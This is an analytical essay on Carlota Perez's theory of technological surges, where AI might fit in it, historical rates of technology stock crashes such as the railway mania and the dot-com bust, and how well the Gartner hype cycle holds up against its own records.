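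This is a reasonable way to write history, but it makes the theory hard to refute. In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) hoped to compare the economic data that different scholars had used to count and date revolutions, but gave up because the data were too scarce and too disputed. Other writers count two, three or four revolutions instead of five, and they concluded that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, since each is meant for a different question. If so, a forecaster has no reason to trust Perez's dates over anyone else's.

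Exceptions don't count for much against Perez's theory either. Shortform's summary of her book, *Technological Revolutions & Financial Capital*, gives the example of American share speculation between 1903 and 1907, in the middle of a supposed golden age. Perez called it a "frenzied Synergy" and said that the model was meant to be impressionistic.

The claim that a crash always comes before the golden age looks more solid, since this happened in all four completed surges. But three in four of the investment booms that William Gildea studied ended in a bust. At that rate, four booms picked at random would all go bust about 32% of the time. Perez's four crashes therefore don't show that technological revolutions are more prone to crash than ordinary booms. She also chose only technologies that changed the whole economy, so forecasters can't use her theory to estimate how often a frenzy collapses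 and the technology comes to little, as could happen with AI.

Some outcomes would still count strongly against the theory, such as a golden age that arrives without a crash or without government reform, or a new revolution that starts before information technology has had a golden age. To test for these, researchers would need a measure of a golden age, and Perez came close to offering one in 2012. She pointed out that the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, but only about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. If that share fell back to a third while finance remained unregulated and no further crash had occurred, the result would be hard to reconcile with her account. However, this measure covers only two of the five surges and one country.

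### What Perez forecast

Perez's first forecast was correct and covered a long period. She told Lebdioui that while studying the oil shock of the 1970s, she realised that cheap microelectronics would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation. She was publishing on the subject by 1983, although the importance of computers was already known by then. *Time* had just named the computer its "Machine of the Year" for 1982.

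The 2002 book was bolder. When many investors had given up on internet companies, Perez argued that the dot-com crash was the turning point of a revolution that was only half finished. The economist W. Brian Arthur drew the same conclusion in March 2002, writing that the golden age "has yet to come". They were right that the technology had a long way to go. By 2021, as Stratechery noted, more than four billion people had access to the internet.

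Readers of Perez's book had some reason to think the golden age was close, and Roehner wrote in January 2003 that the synergy phase had already begun. After the 2008 financial crisis, Perez extended the turning point to include it. Her slides from October 2011 dated the turning point "2000 & 2007/8-????" (Perez 2011). In 2012 she wrote that "the pendulum is ready to swing back" towards production and active government.

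By Perez's account, the shift to deployment didn't happen. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger who has known her work since 2005, repeatedly asked her when deployment would begin, and she kept answering that finance hadn't yet corrected itself. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s and said that the surge had produced two frenzies but no golden age so far. *Interviews and Podcasts*, on her website, lists a 2020 interview titled "Corona can lead to a golden age". In October 2025 she told Lebdioui that the installation and the turning point were both the longest on record.

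A forecaster who relied on the table would have badly underestimated the length of the latest turning point. Earlier ones had lasted between two and 14 years, so one that began with the 2008 crisis should have ended by 2022. strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*, a 2017 article based on a conversation with Perez, gave a maximum of 17 years, but that limit passed in 2025. The error is larger if the count starts from the dot-com crash.

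Perez has offered several explanations for the delay. In 2017 she said that people live longer, so the older generation has taken longer to hand over power to people who grew up with digital technology. In 2025 she blamed governments, which responded to the crashes of 2000 and 2008 with "free money to continue the casino" and so never forced finance to change. The second fits her mechanism well because it explains why a frenzy could return after a crash. But she offered both after the delay had appeared, and neither would have helped anyone predict its length.

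Perez's best defence is that her prediction of a golden age was always conditional. In her 2002 book she wrote that it "can follow, depending on the institutional and social choices made". She thinks governments haven't made those choices, so on her account the forecast hasn't failed. This is a fair reply, since she stated the condition in advance. In the 2025 interview she made the condition more specific, saying that governments have to give innovation a direction, rein in monopolies and finance, and spread the gains through welfare, education and infrastructure. She dismissed the European Union's Green Deal and the American Inflation Reduction Act as "isolated patches".

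The condition protects the theory but removes most of its forecasting value. To use the theory, a forecaster has to predict when governments will carry out reforms on the scale of the welfare state, and Perez gives no method for that beyond observing that such reforms usually take a major crisis. The reforms may also never happen. In its column on AI, The Irish Times recalled the historian A.J.P. Taylor's remark that countries can reach turning points and fail to turn.

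### Has the golden age already happened?

Some readers of Perez think she has misjudged the present. In October 2015 the investor Jerry Neumann published *The Deployment Age* on Reaction Wheel. It described history as surges of innovation followed by "quieter periods of adaptation" and held that the first half of the information technology surge was over. Neumann had doubts about Perez's theory but thought that successfully predicting the next ten years would go a long way towards proving it.

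Those ten years ended in October 2025, and the result is mixed. Companies did build digital technology into almost everything, which fits a deployment period. But the decade ended in a huge investment boom around a new technology, which is hard to describe as quiet adaptation. The Irish Times reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026.

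Thompson made the strongest case that deployment has already happened. In the two decades after the dot-com crash, the internet reached most of the world, and some of the best investment returns came from large, established companies, as Perez's idea of production capital would suggest. Cloud computing made starting a software company almost routine. Governments also worked closely with technology companies, although in China this included mass surveillance and censorship. Thompson was unsure about all this, but thought the surge looked mature by 2021.

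The disagreement is about what counts as a golden age. If it means that the technology spreads through the whole economy, which is what Perez says the vertical axis of her curve measures, Thompson has the better case. If it means that most people share in the gains, Perez can reply that inequality never fell as it did after 1945. That reply is harder to defend because her own examples of bad synergies include Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, where mass production spread without most people sharing in the gains.

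### Where does AI belong?

Perez counts AI as a further leap within the information technology revolution because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, and all three help to mechanise mental work. She compares AI to plastics, which spread into every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the oil and mass production revolution. She also compares it to electricity, which transformed cities and factories from the 1890s but which she counts as part of the age of steel because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel.

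In 2025 Perez listed three features that make a set of technologies a revolution: it raises productivity across the economy, the skills it needs reinforce each other, and it provides a new infrastructure that widens markets, as canals, railways and the internet did. AI could well have the first two, but the third is more doubtful because AI companies reach their customers over the existing internet.

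AI's dependence on computing is weaker evidence than it seems that AI belongs to the computing revolution. Cars needed cheap steel and microprocessors need electricity, but Perez doesn't place either in the age of steel, electricity and heavy engineering. She also accepts that a technology can begin in one revolution and lead the next. Cheap Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, in the middle of the railway age, and became the basis of the revolution that followed. She writes that AI may lay the groundwork for breakthroughs in biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields that could lead a sixth revolution. AI could therefore turn out to be part of the current revolution, as plastics were part of theirs, or help start the next one, as steel did, and nobody can tell which yet.

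Other people think that AI is the start of a sixth surge. This fits the dates of past surges, whose big bangs came 33 to 63 years apart, so the next one after 1971 was due between 2004 and 2034. Perez's main difficulty with this view is that it skips a stage, because in her account information technology hasn't yet had its golden age.

Perez's 2002 book describes a revolution at its start as "a small fact and a big promise". ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gained users far faster than that description suggests, and Morgan Stanley expected worldwide spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion by 2029. If a surge began in 2022, its irruption phase was unusually fast, which is a reason to doubt that its installation period will last as long as earlier ones did.

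Battelle, in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025), sides with Perez and points out that technology executives gain from the opposite view. In Perez's theory, governments should leave a young revolution largely to investors and regulate a mature one, so an executive who says that AI is a new age is also arguing for deregulation. That is a reason to treat the claim with caution, though it doesn't make it false. Battelle suggests that AI may be the turning point of the internet revolution if it gives everyone, not only a few rich companies, control over the data that the internet produced. This changes the meaning of the term, because for Perez a turning point is a crash followed by reform, and a technology can't take the place of either.

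Many market commentators use the theory more simply, treating the present boom as a frenzy that will end in a crash. In January 2026, for example, Real Investment Advice wrote that its concern about an AI bubble was "grounded in the work" of Perez. The Irish Times column in August 2025 placed AI in "that manic installation phase" and expected a crash, or several, before any golden age. Perez told the paper that financial markets were more interested in speculation than in productive investment, and that with global debt at more than three times GDP, a collapse could set off "gigantic instability".

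That reading doesn't fit Perez's table neatly. If the turning point began in 2000, a frenzy around AI would be the third in the same revolution, after the dot-com and housing bubbles. The nearest precedent is steel, which had several crashes in the 1890s, but those came within about five years of each other. Her explanation that governments rescued finance each time can account for a third frenzy, but it could also account for a fourth.

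Other writers place AI near the end of the information technology surge. daily.dev's *AI could be the end of the digital wave* summarises an argument based on three observations. Startup funding collapsed in 2022, AI's breakthroughs came from rich incumbents instead of small newcomers, and digital platforms have already saturated most of the industries they can reach. On this view, AI will make existing computing more efficient, much as lean production refined mass production, and the next revolution will come from elsewhere. The first observation is out of date, since AI has brought investors back.

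### The dates each reading implies

The theory gives no dates for AI, but they can be estimated from the durations in the table. If AI began a surge in 2022 and installation lasts between 15 and 29 years, as it has so far, the crash would come between 2037 and 2051. A turning point of two to 14 years would then put the start of the golden age between 2039 and 2065. If the installation of information technology is counted as lasting until 2008, the latest date for the AI crash would move to 2059.

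The choice of big bang matters almost as much. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone writing in 2060 might pick either event. The crash would come between 2027 and 2041 if the surge began in 2012, and between 2032 and 2046 if it began in 2017.

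If AI is in a frenzy, the best guide to when it will end is how long past frenzies lasted. The boom of the 1920s took about nine years to reach the crash of 1929, and the internet boom took about five to reach the crash of 2000. An AI frenzy that started in late 2022 would therefore end between 2027 and 2031. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* reaches a similar date using its own assumptions, which don't come from Perez. It assumes that investors need to see a business case by 2028, but that the technology won't be capable enough until 2032 and companies won't have adopted it widely until 2038.

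| Reading of AI | Who holds it | What comes next | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further leap within information technology | Perez | A golden age, if governments reform | No date |
| Frenzy before a crash | The Irish Times, Advance | A crash | About 2027–31 |
| Start of a sixth surge in 2022 | Technology executives, according to Battelle | A long build-up, then a crash | 2037–51 |
| Late stage of information technology | daily.dev | Exhaustion, then a revolution in another field | By 2041 |

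The last date is based on the assumption that deployment began in 2003, after the dot-com recession, and lasts 13 to 38 years, as earlier deployment periods did. The rows also overlap. Perez expects a crash before the golden age, so she could accept the frenzy reading as well as her own.

The theory offers no way to tell in advance whether a crash will come by 2031 or after 2037. A crash in 2028 would best fit the frenzy reading, but people who believe in a sixth surge could still call it an early, local bubble. Thompson notes that there were many of these between the microprocessor and the dot-com crash.

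Attempts to pick the next revolution also have a discouraging record. In 2012 Perez listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and new materials as the revolutionary technologies of the future. Thompson, writing a year before ChatGPT appeared, thought crypto was the most obvious candidate.

None of these dates refers to capability, and a crash doesn't necessarily stop a technology from improving. Roehner noted in January 2003 that the price of computer chips was falling faster than in earlier decades, even though the economy had slowed.

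## Do investment crashes slow the technologies behind them?

Share prices have crashed around most major new technologies, but this has rarely stopped people from using them. Britain's railways in the 1840s and the internet after 2000 both gained customers while their investors were losing most of their money. Construction did fall, although railway construction took three years to start falling. AI could suffer more, because developers have relied on ever more computing power to improve their models, and investors pay for much of that computing power.

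Perez predicts a fall in asset prices, while Gartner predicts a fall in expectations. Most of the historical evidence is about share prices, so it tests Perez's claim more directly than Gartner's.

### How often prices crash

Gildea's finding that three in four booms ended in a bust doesn't show how often new technologies crash, because his list leaves out technologies that never had a boom. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch instead started with 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, which they took from the literature on long waves. They compare the usual approach of studying only booms to studying the diets of winning racehorses without checking whether the losers ate the same food.

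Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise in prices followed by a large fall a "boom and bust episode". They count it as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors were entering the market and a recognisable story about the technology was circulating. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, clearly qualify. They cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation around insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of diabetic children.

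Other cases are harder to classify. Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed American Bell Telephone's share price from Boston newspapers. It rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230. They couldn't settle whether this was a bubble.

The best source for an overall rate is *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018). It uses statistical tests to look for bubbles in the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. Bubbles appeared in about 73% of cases, according to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The paper counts any rapid rise followed by a decline as a bubble, so its figure includes crashes that Goldfarb and Kirsch might not call bubbles.

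The rate for AI should be a little higher than 73%, because AI shares have already boomed. If one in ten of the 51 innovations never boomed, then 81% of those that did went on to crash (0.73 ÷ 0.9). A forecaster could reasonably start from a 75% to 80% chance that AI shares will fall a long way at some point, though this doesn't predict when. The estimate may be too high, because the tests covered only innovations with publicly traded companies, and a technology without them can't have a stock market crash.

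### What makes a bubble more likely

Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely. Investors are unsure how anyone will make money from the technology, or who will. They can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on the technology. A persuasive story leads many investors to the same belief, and novices can easily invest.

Electric arc lighting led to an investment bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio, where the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square with twelve arc lamps in April 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company, and its shares hardly traded. In London, small investors could buy shares in many lighting companies and had two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the British company selling Brush's system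 lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

One weakness of this framework is that novices and stories are part of the definition of a bubble, so finding them in bubbles is unsurprising. A fairer test is whether the conditions predict booms and busts of any kind. A second weakness is that some technologies met the conditions but had no bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss these cases and don't claim that the conditions are necessary or sufficient. To their credit, they fixed the framework using the 58 older technologies before applying it to 30 newer ones, including the internet.

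In 2025 Goldfarb judged that AI met all four conditions. Nobody knows whether chip makers, data centre owners, model developers or ordinary software companies will end up with the profits. Anyone can try a chatbot, which helps novices feel they understand the business. Pure plays were the weakest match, because several leading AI developers were private companies, but that is changing. In July 2026 econjared reported in *updating our ai bubble call* that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had held the largest initial public offering on record, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to sell shares.

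### Can prices crash if nobody is foolish?

The financial economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi argue that stock prices can rise and collapse around a successful technology even if every investor is rational. They set out a model of this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, a 2005 working paper that became a journal article in 2009.

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. Companies try it on a small scale. If it fails, the economy as a whole barely notices, so investors who hold many different shares don't demand much extra return for the risk.
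2. The trials go well. Investors expect higher profits, and share prices rise.
3. Continued success makes it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Any later disappointment would then hurt almost every company at once, and investors can't avoid that risk by spreading their money. They demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

Suppose a company will earn $5 a share every year forever and investors want a 5% return. The share is worth $5 ÷ 0.05 = $100. If expected earnings rise to $8 but investors now want 10%, the share is worth only $80, so its price has fallen even though the business has improved.

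In the model, the economy adopts the technology at a set date if

expected gain ≥ −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting to the technology, γ is how much people dislike risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A increases with the time left to benefit. With the model's standard settings, the expected gain must be at least about four percentage points a year, compared with an average productivity of 12% under the old technology.

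The model is also a reason to be careful with historical patterns. Its investors never expect a crash, and on average they earn a fair return. The crash stands out because historians study the technologies that the economy went on to adopt, and in those cases the risk spread to everyone.

Pastor and Veronesi found some support for their theory in the dot-com crash. Between 1997 and 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index became three times as volatile, and its sensitivity to the wider market doubled. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the crash depends on having a set date for the adoption decision. Just before that date, a little good news can move the economy from "never adopt" to "adopt now", and risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising. The model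 also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but in the dot-com crash profits fell too. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested the theory on the daily prices of British railway shares in the 1840s and found little evidence for it.

The rational explanation is therefore a poor guide to the crashes people usually have in mind. But it does show that a fall in AI shares wouldn't prove that AI had failed. Gutierrez and Ready found that the prices and profitability of AI companies rose together from late 2022 to the end of 2025. They think that if AI shares crash, wider adoption is unlikely to be the cause. Disappointing profits are the likelier trigger, as they were in 2000, and a company's profits can disappoint while its technology improves.

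### Railways kept opening for years

The best-known index of British railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 by the end of 1849. The table shows what happened to the railways themselves, using figures from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Miles added is each year's mileage minus the previous year's.

| Year | Miles in service | Miles added | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
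| 1845 | 2,536 | 296 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 606 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 803 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 1,182 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 869 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 625 | £2,080 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 269 | £2,220 |

Railway mileage more than doubled while share prices were collapsing. Companies opened the most new track in 1848, three years after the share peak, and annual openings didn't fall below the 1845 pace until 1851. Use grew as well. Total revenue, calculated as miles times revenue per mile, rose by more than half, from about £8.8 million in 1845 to £13.8 million in 1850. Investors suffered because the new lines cost 50% to 100% more and earned less than promoters had promised.

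Railway building continued for so long because investors put down only a small deposit at first, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and the company could later call on them for the rest. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that railway investment peaked in 1847 and was still far higher in early 1850 than in 1845.

The crash probably did prevent some British railways from being built. Parliament had approved about 8,000 miles of new line, but companies had built only about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s. Many of the unbuilt lines would have lost money, though, so it is hard to call all of this a delay. People on both sides of the argument in 1845 thought Britain would eventually need 20,000 to 30,000 miles. The network reached about 20,000, but not until around 1920.

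British investors put about £70 million into railways during an earlier mania, in the 1830s. Share prices fell early on, and several famous economists later judged the episode a failure. But by 1844 the investors had earned more than they would have on government bonds. Whether the boom counts as a bust depends on the end date a researcher chooses, which is another reason to treat base rates of crashes as approximate.

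### The internet kept gaining users

The Nasdaq index rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then fell 77% to 1,185 in September 2002. The figures below are year-end values for the Nasdaq, the International Telecommunication Union's estimates of internet users worldwide, and estimates of world traffic from the network equipment maker Cisco. Traffic is in petabytes (millions of gigabytes) a month.

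| Year | Nasdaq | Internet users | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2,193 | 190 million | 12 |
| 2000 | 2,471 | 410 million | 84 |
| 2002 | 1,336 | 660 million | 405 |
| 2004 | 2,175 | 910 million | 1,477 |

The internet gained about 220 million users in the two years before the end of 2000 and about 250 million in each of the next two-year periods. Traffic growth slowed from a factor of about 2.6 a year to 2.2 and then 1.9, but traffic was still nearly doubling every year. Some slowing is normal as a technology spreads, and nobody can know how fast the internet would have grown without the crash.

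Network construction fared much worse than network use. American telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Traffic could keep growing because most of the fibre-optic cable they had already laid was still unused. As Stratechery points out, the broadband networks built in the bubble served the internet for the next two decades.

The effect on research depended on who funded it. According to the National Science Foundation, research and development by American companies fell only about 4% in 2002 and soon recovered. Venture capital, which funds start-ups, fell by about four-fifths between 2000 and 2003.

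Radio is a more extreme case. RCA's shares lost 97% of their value between 1929 and 1932, and their price didn't recover until the 1960s. Yet the proportion of American households with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940, through the worst depression in the country's history.

### Why London stayed dark

Electric lighting in London is the clearest case of a crash followed by stagnation. After the bubble burst in 1882, London lacked widespread electric lighting until well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that British companies lost years of experience building and running the new systems.

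One account blames the slow growth of electric lighting in Britain on the aftermath of the bubble, especially a restrictive law that the gas companies had lobbied for. It let local authorities buy out a lighting company after 21 years, which discouraged investment that would take long to pay off. Building picked up after Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. The law may therefore have slowed electric lighting more than the crash did, although the crash had made the law easier to pass.

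The stagnation was also local. American and European companies went on improving electric light, and Britain could buy the results later. A crash that led one country to restrict AI heavily might hold back its use there for a decade with little effect on the capabilities of the best systems elsewhere.

### What a crash would do to AI

Investment in AI is now so large that a fall would matter well beyond the technology industry. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, though not all of it was for AI. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

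Paul Kedrosky, an investor who writes about technology, told the journalist Derek Thompson in 2026 that AI was probably one of the five largest capital-spending bubbles in history. He compared it to canals, railways and fibre-optic cable, and expected a series of crashes. All of those networks remained useful after their investors lost money.

Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. It warns that over $3.5 trillion, about half of the total, is at risk of write-downs by 2030 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*). It also thinks that data centres will bring in at most $3.6 trillion of the $8.5 trillion their owners need (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). This forecast mostly covers data centres that don't exist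 yet, so it doesn't contradict Warren and Gildea's finding that revenue more than covers the cost of those already running. Providers could also avoid much of the loss by building less.

A crash could delay AI more than past crashes delayed railways or the internet, for three reasons. The most important is that developers have improved AI models partly by using much more computing power each time. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. If it stopped growing, AI would lose one of its main sources of progress, even if all existing chips stayed in use. A railway line that opened in 1846, by contrast, carried passengers just as well in 1850 even if nobody built another.

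AI hardware also ages quickly. Cables from 1999 were still useful 20 years later, but technology companies typically write off AI chips over about five or six years. A long slump would outlast the hardware left from the boom.

Several leading AI developers rely on investors to pay for their research, so they look more like the start-ups that lost most of their funding after 2000 than like the large companies that barely cut their research budgets. Debt could make a crash more harmful, and much of the outside money in AI data centres is debt. Financial History (2021) argues that bubbles do the most harm when people borrow to buy the assets and banks are exposed to the losses.

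There are also good reasons to expect a shorter delay. Spending has risen so fast that it would remain high even after a severe cut. If the four companies halved their third-quarter spending, as American telecommunications companies halved theirs over three years, they would still spend about $105 billion a quarter, slightly less than in the third quarter of 2025. They would still be adding computing power, though more slowly, and each new generation of chips does more for the same money.

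The data centres would also still be there if their owners went bankrupt. The revenue Gartner says owners need is mostly a return on what they paid. If revenue came to 42% of that ($3.6 trillion out of $8.5 trillion), a buyer who paid about 42% of the original cost could roughly break even on Gartner's terms. New owners could then charge less for computing power, as happened with fibre. This would help companies that use AI and could help researchers who can't afford today's prices. The methods for training models would survive too, and researchers could keep improving them with the computers they had.

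A crash would therefore probably slow improvements in AI's capabilities more than it slowed the use of AI. It would do the most damage if lenders and investors withdrew together and stayed away for longer than the existing chips lasted. The railway and internet crashes don't show how likely that is, because both technologies could improve without investors spending more every year.

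## Do new technologies follow the Gartner hype cycle?

Most new technologies don't follow the Gartner hype cycle. Going by Gartner's own charts, perhaps one in five passes through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide use. A technology that falls into the "trough of disillusionment" is more likely to stay there than to climb out. Early excitement often outruns what a technology can do, so the curve has some value as a warning, but it is a poor basis for predicting a recovery.

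### How Gartner builds the curve

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. It is the sum of two curves. A bell-shaped curve of expectations rises as vendors and the media promote a new technology, and falls as early users run into its faults. An S-curve of maturity starts flat, climbs as engineers improve the product, and levels off. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, call these hype-driven expectations and technology maturity. The bell produces the peak, the S-curve produces the plateau, and the trough is the dip between them.

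But expectations and maturity have different units, so adding them requires deciding how much maturity equals one point of expectations. That decision can determine whether the sum has a trough. In the invented example below, expectations follow 100 × e^(−(t−2)²/2) and maturity, as a percentage of its final level, follows 100 ÷ (1 + e^(4−t)), where t is time in years.

| Year | Expectations | Maturity (%) | Sum if full maturity counts as 50 | Sum if full maturity counts as 400 |
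|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 | 61 | 5 | 63 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 12 | 106 | 148 |
| 3 | 61 | 27 | 74 | 168 |
| 4 | 14 | 50 | 39 | 214 |
| 5 | 1 | 73 | 38 | 294 |
| 6 | 0 | 88 | 44 | 352 |
| 7 | 0 | 95 | 48 | 381 |
| 8 | 0 | 98 | 49 | 393 |

If full maturity counts as 50, the curve peaks at 106, falls to a trough of 38 and recovers to 49, much as Gartner draws it. If it counts as 400, the curve rises every year, although the technology and the public's feelings about it are the same. By drawing one shape for every technology, Gartner in effect chooses a weighting that always produces a trough.

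Gartner has also changed what the vertical axis measures. Linden and Fenn labelled it "visibility" in 2003, but in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* it measures expectations. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, newspapers write more about self-driving cars, but readers expect less of them. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023), Shi and Herniman list this ambiguity as a weakness of the model and doubt that one measure can represent everyone involved with a technology.

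An earlier version avoided these problems. Howard Fosdick, whom Linden and Fenn credited with noticing that hype comes before maturity, drew usability and publicity as separate curves in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*. He proposed measuring publicity by counting, for example, trade press articles, conferences and the industry analysts discussing the technology. He observed that publicity for many technologies peaks before people use them. This claim is narrower than Gartner's and much easier to check.

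### How a technology gets its place on the chart

Gartner's analysts place young technologies on the hype cycle mainly by how much people are talking about them, and older ones mainly by performance and adoption, so positions near the peak and near the plateau mostly measure different things.

The dots are also hard to compare with each other. Linden and Fenn explained that each technology has its own vertical scale, so a specialised networking technology at its peak may get less attention than a popular consumer product in its trough. A technology can also appear in different places on different charts. In 2003 they thought speech recognition was probably on the slope in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers.

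Gartner also estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau: under two years, two to five, five to ten, more than ten, or never. The 2003 guide lists signs that analysts can use to make this estimate. Fast technologies are easy to use, run on existing infrastructure, have several strong vendors and spread quickly from consumers to companies. Slow ones may need new science, new infrastructure, scarce skills or regulatory approval, or they may attract interest far beyond what they can do. These signs are sensible, but analysts must still use their judgment to decide how many years each one adds.

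The plateau has a fairly definite starting point, when about 30% of the technology's target audience has adopted it, but the audience can change. If 600 of 10,000 potential customers use a product, adoption is 6%. If analysts later decide that there were only ever 2,000 potential customers, adoption rises to 30% without any new customers. Linden and Fenn acknowledged that audiences can shrink in this way, and cited expert systems and virtual reality as technologies that ended up in niches.

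### Testing the curve on Gartner's records

*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*) is the most thorough academic test of the hype cycle. It reviews earlier studies of hype and then follows a group of technologies through Gartner's charts.

The review covered 23 published results. The original researchers had described nine of them as hype cycles, but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four, or 17% of the total. That share is probably too high for technologies in general, because researchers who study hype tend to choose hyped technologies. The studies also used different measures, including patents, press coverage and internet searches, and a technology may show a peak and trough in one but not another.

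For the second test, they tracked 46 energy and utility technologies on the charts from 2003 to 2009. On average the technologies moved 0.23 stages a year, or 1.4 stages over the six years. Gartner says a normal technology takes five to eight years to pass through all five stages, which would mean moving about four to six stages in that time. At the observed speed, passing through all five would take about 22 years (5 ÷ 0.23), or 17 years if we count only the four moves from the first stage to the last.

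The charts show few of the 46 technologies passing through the cycle. Most disappeared from the charts before the last stage, and four appeared only at the last stage, so the charts recorded no peak or trough for those four.

Energy may be an unusually slow industry, since power stations and grids last for decades, so the result might not apply to software. But 22 years is longer than even the one or two decades Gartner allows for its slowest technologies. The data also favoured the model, because the analysts who placed these technologies already believed in the curve and could only place them on it. Even so, the technologies didn't move along it as Gartner said they would.

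### How many technologies complete the cycle?

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviewed Gartner's main chart, which covers emerging technologies, for every year from 2000 to 2016. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, more than 50 appeared in only one year. Mullany named only four that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved more or less predictably through the whole cycle: cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink.

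The Economist extended this work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then to despondency and finally to wide use. Many others become widely used without a period of disappointment. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover.

If 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and these are the 40% that climb out of the trough, then 50 must have entered it (20 ÷ 0.4), and 30 of those never recover. The other 50 never enter the trough. Some of these become widely used and others may fade away, but the two estimates don't show how many do each.

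The calculation assumes that both estimates describe the same set of technologies, and that every technology that leaves the trough goes on to wide use. The second assumption could easily be wrong, since a technology may recover a little and then stall. The table shows how much this assumption affects the result.

| Out of 100 technologies | If all that recover reach wide use | If three in four do |
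|---|---|---|
| Enter the trough | 50 | 67 |
| Rise again | 20 | 27 |
| Complete the cycle | 20 | 20 |
| Never rise again | 30 | 40 |
| Never enter the trough | 50 | 33 |

Since 40% of technologies in the trough recover, people are wrong to cite the hype cycle as reassurance that disappointment is a stage on the way to success. A forecaster who gave every technology in the trough a 95% chance of recovery would have a Brier score of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for one who said 40% every time. The first forecaster's skill score is therefore −1.26, much worse than the score of zero for always saying 40%. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except that Gartner had placed it in the trough should expect it to stay there.

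Forecasters know much more than that about AI, and The Economist's figures are rough. Mullany's four technologies are about 2% of the 200, a tenth of The Economist's share. The two counts probably differ because Mullany required Gartner to have spotted the technology early and followed it along the curve, while The Economist used a looser test of whether the technology had gone through the pattern. Forecasters who use a base rate for the hype cycle therefore need to say which version they mean.

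### What Gartner's lists leave out

Both counts also depend on which technologies Gartner's analysts chose to list. Mullany found that several major technologies had spread without appearing early, or at all, on the emerging technologies chart. If successes like these are missing, the true share of technologies that skip the trough is higher than the charts suggest.

Other errors make the technologies look less successful than they were. Analysts drop technologies from a chart of emerging ones partly because they are no longer emerging, so a disappearance can mean success as well as failure. Analysts also rename, split and merge technologies. In 2003 Linden and Fenn noted that grid computing had split into commercial and scientific grids, and that machine learning and regression had merged into data mining. A researcher who follows only the original names will count all of these technologies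 as having vanished.

Recent entries are also hard to classify. A technology that entered the trough in 2022 had only two years to climb out before The Economist published its estimate. If researchers count such technologies as failures, they overstate how many never recover, and if they leave them out, the sample contains only older technologies, which may behave differently.

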